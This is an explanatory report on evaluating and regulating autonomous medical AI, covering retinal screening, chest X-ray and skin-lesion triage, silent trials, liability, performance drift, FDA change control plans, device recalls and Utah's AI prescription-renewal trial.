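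Some systems reject too few unreadable images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different algorithm at a community health centre in India. Human graders considered the images of 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of them in patients with cataracts, but the algorithm rejected only about four. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, another system rejected 20.9% of patients' images, whereas experts rejected 13.1%. Rejecting too many images takes up specialists' time, but if the software rejects too few, it diagnoses eyes that nobody can see properly. A developer should therefore separately test the rule for rejecting images, using ones that experts have judged unreadable.

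### Clearing normal X-rays and harmless skin lesions

Some autonomous systems have a still narrower job: they clear the easy cases and leave the rest to doctors. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays that show no abnormality. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in patients whose doctors suspect cancer, and can rule out cancer without a dermatologist's review.

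The main motive for deploying autonomous medical AI is a shortage of specialists. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

Such a system saves radiologists less work when it is set to miss fewer abnormal images. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which systems passed more than 99% of abnormal X-rays to a radiologist but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. With 500 normal and 500 abnormal X-rays, a system that passes on exactly 99% of the abnormal ones would wrongly clear five and spare radiologists from reading 140 to 335 normal ones.

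*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* reports the effect of a looser threshold in a Dutch test of 1,670 X-rays.

| Setting | Cleared as normal | Of these, not normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 314 | 60 |
| Vendor's default | 753 | 311 |

The default setting cleared 2.4 times as many X-rays but made five times as many mistakes. Not all of them would have harmed a patient, since doctors disagree about whether minor or long-standing changes count as abnormal. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals start using such systems. Even with a truly normal X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and software that analyzes only the image can't take the patient's history or symptoms into account.

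Results for one product don't necessarily apply to another from the same company. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, Oxipit's ChestEye classed 93 of 263 abnormal X-rays as having no findings. ChestEye is a separate tool from ChestLink, Oxipit's autonomous product, where that miss rate would be alarming.

ChestLink was the first autonomous X-ray reporting system to receive the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. In April 2026, UK hospitals still could not use it autonomously because radiation rules require a human to sign each report.

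DERM has got further in England. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, allows DERM's use while researchers gather more evidence. The period is three years, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged. One restriction is that a dermatologist should also review patients with the two darkest skin types, according to *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* by Daly, the chief executive of Skin Analytics.

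A missed melanoma can spread before the next examination, so repeat screening offers much less protection than it does for retinopathy. The developers therefore set a higher sensitivity target of at least 95% for melanoma. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals. Across 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, two versions of DERM had a melanoma sensitivity between 95% and 100%.

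In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the results cover two versions of the algorithm because Skin Analytics changed it partway through. Another weakness is that many outcomes remained unconfirmed. If DERM flags 95 of 100 melanomas and doctors later diagnose only two of the five it missed, the other three are left out of the calculation, and sensitivity appears to be 98% (95 of 97) rather than 95%. In their *Response*, the developers partly accept the point about missing outcomes but deny that it substantially undermines the results. They add that DERM stayed above its targets in about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS sites. This much larger sample doesn't solve the problem if nobody follows up the lesions that DERM clears.

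Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the system has cleared. The sample has to be large, because if one cleared X-ray in 200 has an abnormality the system missed, re-reading 500 would find only two or three on average.

### Silent trials and local testing

NHS England advises hospitals to move DERM to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. One way for a hospital to gain confidence in a system is a silent trial, which has four steps:

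1. The hospital connects the system to its own cameras, scanners or records and runs it on live patients' data.
2. Staff treat patients as usual, without seeing the system's results.
3. Experts establish the correct diagnosis independently, including for patients the system cleared.
4. The hospital compares the two and decides whether to use the system, change its threshold or reject it.

The usual cautionary example is a model that Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, provided to hundreds of hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic's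 own figures had been much better. The company later released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

The problem extends beyond sepsis and beyond products that skipped FDA review. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that Sarah Eskreis-Winkler of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York evaluated FDA-approved tools in routine use and found that they may fall short of published results, especially at centres that treat many women who have had breast-conserving therapy.

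Researchers in Hong Kong ran a silent trial and then a randomised one to test an AI system that checks retinal scans for swelling. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports that the system detected 98.8% of cases in a silent test on 603 patients. The researchers then randomly assigned 276 patients with suspected swelling either to automatic referral or to a referral decision that took the AI report into account. The rate of unnecessary referrals was 24.1% in the AI group, compared with 69.1% under automatic referral, and none of the patients whom doctors decided not to refer had the disease. But the AI group included only about 42 patients with swelling, so by the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%.

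Small samples are an even bigger problem for a single clinic. If it tests 100 patients and 20 have retinopathy, software that detects 17 of them has a measured sensitivity of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. That is too wide to confirm the pivotal trial's result. The clinic can still detect large problems, such as a refusal rate of 37%, and it can combine its data with those of similar clinics.

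A silent trial also can't show how staff will react to the results or whether patients will attend their referrals. It creates an ethical problem if the hidden output correctly identifies a disease that the doctors have missed. The hospital should decide beforehand who will check urgent findings and when they may tell the treating doctor. Someone outside the treating team can do this without revealing the other results.

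### Who is liable when no doctor reviews the result

When a doctor uses AI as an aid, the manufacturer's instructions usually make the doctor responsible for the final decision. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how those instructions could apply when no doctor looks at the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose the system. The UK has no established framework for deciding between them.

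IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a primary care doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph has no way to catch the software's mistakes. It also gives the company a financial reason to keep the error rate low. The American Medical Association has similarly argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it.

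A clear intended use limits risk and also helps to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the clinic. If staff use the wrong camera, test a patient who already has retinopathy, or ignore the system's refusal to give a result, the clinic has departed from the intended use, and the mistake is largely the clinic's rather than the manufacturer's.

A contract between a manufacturer and a clinic settles which of them pays, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier for an injured patient to win a claim. New European Union rules will treat software as a product, so patients harmed by a defect will not have to prove negligence. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But a device that misses one case in eight, as expected from its published trial results, may not be defective. A patient whose case is missed could therefore lose their sight even though the device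 worked as authorised and the clinic followed every instruction.

Courts have not yet settled such cases. One solution would be a compensation fund that doesn't require proof of fault, financed by a small charge on each test. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in much the same way. The patients who benefit from cheaper and wider screening would then share the cost of the cases it is known to miss.

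## Medical AI: updating and widening use after authorisation

The trial behind IDx-DR's authorisation took place at ten clinics in 2017. A device can become less accurate after such a trial even if its software stays the same, because the equipment, patients and medical practice around it change. Engineers call this performance drift. The manufacturer may update the software in response, but an update can introduce new mistakes.

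### Why performance drifts

| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A hospital buys an X-ray machine that produces sharper images | The software mistakes normal detail for disease |
| Patients | A clinic starts screening younger people, few of whom have the disease | A larger share of positive results are false alarms |
| Clinical practice | Doctors order scans earlier in an illness | Signs of disease are fainter, and the software misses more |
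| Other software | A new records system reports a blood test in different units | The software misreads the value |

A hospital or manufacturer can look for drift at three points:

1. **Inputs.** Staff track the brightness of images, say, or how many the software rejects. These figures are available the same day but don't show whether the diagnoses are wrong.
2. **Outputs.** Staff track the share of patients who test positive, which is also available at once.
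3. **Outcomes.** Staff compare the software's results with the correct diagnoses. Only this measures accuracy directly.

A change in a system's outputs can have more than one cause. Suppose a clinic's retinal software is as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial, and 20% of the clinic's patients have the disease it detects. About 26% of patients will test positive. If that share falls to 18%, the clinic may be seeing healthier patients, only 10% of whom have the disease. But the share would fall just as far if 20% still had the disease and the software's sensitivity had dropped from 87% to about 49%.

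Patient outcomes would settle the question, but many are learned late or never. Patients who test positive should see a specialist, who can confirm or reject the result, but those who test negative go home, and a missed case may be discovered a year later or not at all. Treatment can also make a prediction impossible to check. If a sepsis warning prompts doctors to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the warning was a false alarm.

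The clinic can have experts check a random sample of patients the software cleared. If 10% of all patients have the disease, about 1.6% of cleared patients will have it at the original sensitivity, and about 2.8% if sensitivity has dropped to 77%. Checking 100 cleared patients a month for three months would find about five missed cases at the original sensitivity and eight after the decline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling results from many clinics gives an answer sooner, but may hide a problem at the one clinic with a new camera.

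### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer must generally apply to FDA again before making a change that alters a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve a list of future changes together with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows:

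1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. It states whether software or a person will install them, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. The protocol includes pass marks set in advance.
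3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

Manufacturers can use these plans under all three of FDA's main routes to market, including the De Novo procedure that IDx-DR went through (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original and the version it replaces. If each version were compared only with the one before, a device could get steadily worse while passing every test. For example, if each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity and still pass, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

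The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer has to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, FDA can seize the device or go to court.

### Three changes to an X-ray tool

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to find more misplaced tubes and to make it work with additional X-ray machines. FDA's example doesn't specify the numbers, so those below are invented.

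If the original sensitivity is 85%, then to pass, a new version must have 95% confidence intervals entirely above 85% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity.

| Proposed change | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new images | Finds 546 of 600 misplaced tubes (91%, interval 88–93%) and clears 1,274 of 1,400 correctly placed ones (91%, interval 89–92%) | Passes, so the manufacturer can install it without a new application |
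| Add a new X-ray machine | Finds 132 of 150 misplaced tubes (88%, interval 82–92%) | Fails, so the manufacturer must not install it |
| Detect collapsed lungs as well | As accurate as for feeding tubes | Outside the plan, so the manufacturer must apply to FDA |

The new machine fails even though 88% is above the original figure, because 150 images are too few to rule out a decline. Under FDA's recommendations, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The protocol should set the sample size in advance, so that the manufacturer can't keep adding images until the machine passes.

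The manufacturer must submit a new application before adding detection of collapsed lungs, however accurate the software is, because FDA has never reviewed a test for that task and missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube. A change on the approved list also needs a new application if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, such as by using a different method to establish the correct diagnosis.

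### Monitoring between updates

FDA also asks manufacturers how, after an update, they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events and detect a decline in the device's performance for one group of patients. It asks whether they have criteria for going back to the previous version. FDA recommends that the labelling tell users about the plan and about changes that affect how they use the device.

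These questions arise when a manufacturer asks for permission to make changes. A manufacturer that leaves its software alone doesn't need a change control plan, although the device's performance may still drift. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), an FDA draft, covers change plans for medical devices in general. In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life cycle. Even final FDA guidance generally contains recommendations, so finalising the life-cycle draft would not by itself oblige anyone to measure accuracy in use. But FDA can impose binding conditions on a new type of device when it authorises the first one through the De Novo procedure.

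### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a prospective trial in patients. Radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices, as calculated in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched FDA's recall database for 950 cleared AI devices in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 (6.3%) of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls.

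Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage counts recalls, so a device recalled several times is counted several times. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, but a large company may also have more customers who notice faults.

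The study relied on public summaries, so it may have missed tests that manufacturers ran. It left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to be recalled. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the numbers.

A later analysis found a similar pattern, but the cause was less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

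| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Whether the product included hardware made a much bigger difference to the estimated risk, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with the AI.

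*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* reports that software changes also contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices, which supports testing the whole device after each change. None of these studies can count undetected drift.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has allowed Doctronic to reduce doctors' involvement in stages. The company's AI system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and Deseret News (2026) reported the announcement on 6 January.

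The permitted list contains more than 170 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes. It excludes controlled substances but includes some drugs that need careful monitoring, such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
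2. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that the drug requires.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

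Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Doctors review fewer decisions as the trial proceeds. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, shows how high the rate of dangerous errors could still be, with 95% confidence, if the doctors had found none.

| Stage | Doctors' review | Possible error rate at the end of the stage |
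|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

The trial moves to the next stage after a set number of patients. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI, among other measures, but the agreement sets no required level for any of them. The state can still demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time, so it could hold the trial back after a bad result.

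The last stage would detect rare errors slowly. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and two of them were dangerous, a 5% sample would include a dangerous one about every ten months on average. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal others sooner.

The agreement does not require malpractice insurance, but Doctronic must have enough money to operate responsibly and must cover claims against the state offices that arise from its work. Injured patients keep their right to sue. The state also agrees not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. For most renewals in the later stages, the named prescriber may never have looked at the case.

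### Results and objections in Utah

Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI and human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewing a long-term prescription, where the main danger is missing a change in the patient's health.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the trial's results after about three months, when it was still in its first stage. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the state considered harm to typical users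 unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The clean record was encouraging but was weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own, because a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The disagreements were more informative, but the company itself analysed them.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the trial in a letter of 20 April and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to a reply sent the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

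Another question is whether the system should have access to patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, weighs the advantages of access against the information that clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since some clinicians also renew prescriptions without seeing the full record, but the answer should depend on the drug. A patient can usually report whether her hay fever tablets still work, but she may not know her latest kidney test result, which can affect the right dose of apixaban.

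Refusing or delaying renewals has risks too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors, and a patient who cannot reach one may run out of a medicine she needs. Starting with a narrower list of drugs would have kept much of the benefit of AI renewals while the state gathered evidence.

### Medical updates compared with vehicle updates

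| | Waymo's cars | Medical device with a change control plan | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark | Waymo | The manufacturer, subject to FDA's approval | The agreement has none |
| Who approves a change outside the plan | Waymo | FDA, if the change could significantly affect safety | The state, if the change alters the agreed procedure |

A company that can approve its own repairs can make them quickly. Waymo finished installing its first school-bus fix eight weeks after the earliest event it linked to the defect. IDx-DR's original review alone took about three months, and a medical manufacturer may face a similar wait for an unplanned repair. Planned changes avoid much of this delay because the manufacturer can install an update as soon as it passes its tests.

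Another advantage of prior approval is that FDA reviews a device's pass marks and recommends that manufacturers summarise them in public documents, whereas Waymo's targets are internal. A regulator could do the same for driverless cars by agreeing on a short list of behaviours, such as stopping for school buses, that the company must retest before every release. Waymo could then update its software as often as it liked, provided each release passed, though the tests would protect only against failures in the listed behaviours.

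People would probably notice the return of an old failure sooner in a self-driving car than in medical AI. A single video of a car passing a stopped school bus shows that something is wrong, but a screening device is expected to miss some cases of retinopathy, so one missed case does not show that the device has become worse.

Medical developers can check for this before an update by running the new software on stored photographs that experts have already graded. The photographs stay the same, which gives these developers an advantage over engineers using traffic simulations, who have to guess how other drivers would react to the car's new behaviour. FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data after an update and tell patients if the new result differs in a way that matters. Someone whose disease the old version missed could then be diagnosed before their next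 screening.
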